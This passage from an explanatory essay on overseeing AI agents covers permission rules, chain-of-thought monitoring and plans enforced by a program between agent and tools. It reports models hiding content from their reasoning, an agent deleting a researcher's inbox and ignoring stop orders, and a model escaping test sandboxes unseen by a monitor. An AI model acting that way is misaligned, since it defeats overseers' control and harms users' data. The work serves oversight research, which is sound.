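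The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. This seems to be because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions, and 148 went ahead, including 133 that a person had approved when the agent asked. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

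Professionals also vary in how closely they watch agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that attention depends on how risky a task feels and how much people trust the agent, but also on time and fatigue. It recommends that limits stay in force when an agent changes its plan, and that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user requested. In the inbox, permission to delete messages would then not count as a request to delete any.

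### How long will the text stay informative?

Besides their plans, many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a unique opportunity for safety, because people or software can check the reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They also warn that these checks are imperfect and may not remain possible.

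Early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most models were fairly easy to monitor, that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning, and that reinforcement learning had not materially changed this at the scale used at the time. The paper also suggested making monitoring easier by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance, but it costs more to run.

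The newest models have weakened that case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

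According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

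Other tests support the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the longest tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning are probably 15–40 minutes long. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

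For a skill interface, the loss is serious but partial. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written reasoning can also choose its next skill that way, leaving the overseer without the reason for the choice. But the model must still output its tool calls, because other software carries them out. Likewise, MAESTRO's orchestrator must name an expert to use it. Text that the system needs to function is therefore likely to outlast text that only accompanies the work, though training could still change what the needed text means. Probing a model's activations might recover some of the missing reasons, but someone would have to interpret the activations, as with the skills that Kobayashi and colleagues found.

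### Plans that bind and plans that comment

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. The instruction was clear, but nothing enforced it. Likewise, if an agent would take the same actions whatever its plan contained, the plan is only commentary, like the target positions that Xie and colleagues' robot barely used.

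A developer can make a plan binding by placing a program between the agent and its tools. While the current step is "archive the newsletters", the program lets the agent search for, read and move messages, but blocks it from deleting or sending them. To delete a message, the agent has to write a new step, which the overseer can see and refuse. Yan built such a program for the standing rules. It forwards each tool call, asks the user about it or blocks it.

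An agent can act against its own commentary without being stopped, so reading the commentary reveals little about what the agent will do. A binding plan is better evidence because a program blocks most actions that depart from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts something outside its stated step in 4% of steps, and that the program misses one in ten of these attempts. The plan would then be wrong about 4% of steps without the program and 0.4% with it. Over 30 independent steps, the chance of at least one action outside the plan would fall from 71% to 11%. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent writing down its reasoning, so it would still hold without a chain of thought.

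The folders in Van Clief and McDermott's system constrain the agent less strictly. If a person corrects the notes from a research stage, the writing stage starts from the corrected version, but no program stops the agent from misreading those notes or going beyond them.

The value of a binding plan depends on how accurately the program that enforces it identifies what each tool does. For 100 unfamiliar tools, the classifier in Yan's program agreed with people on the main action 90% of the time, but on the complete set of actions only 69% of the time. It relied on names and descriptions written by the tools' developers, which no central authority checks, so a tool called "tidy folder" could delete files.

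A capable agent may also get around the limits. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. Of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests stronger barriers also make an agent easier to catch.

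Even a perfectly enforced plan limits only the kinds of action an agent can take. If the inbox agent archives an unpaid invoice along with the newsletters, every call is of a kind that the step "archive the newsletters" allows, so the program lets it through. To catch that mistake, someone has to check which messages the agent moved.
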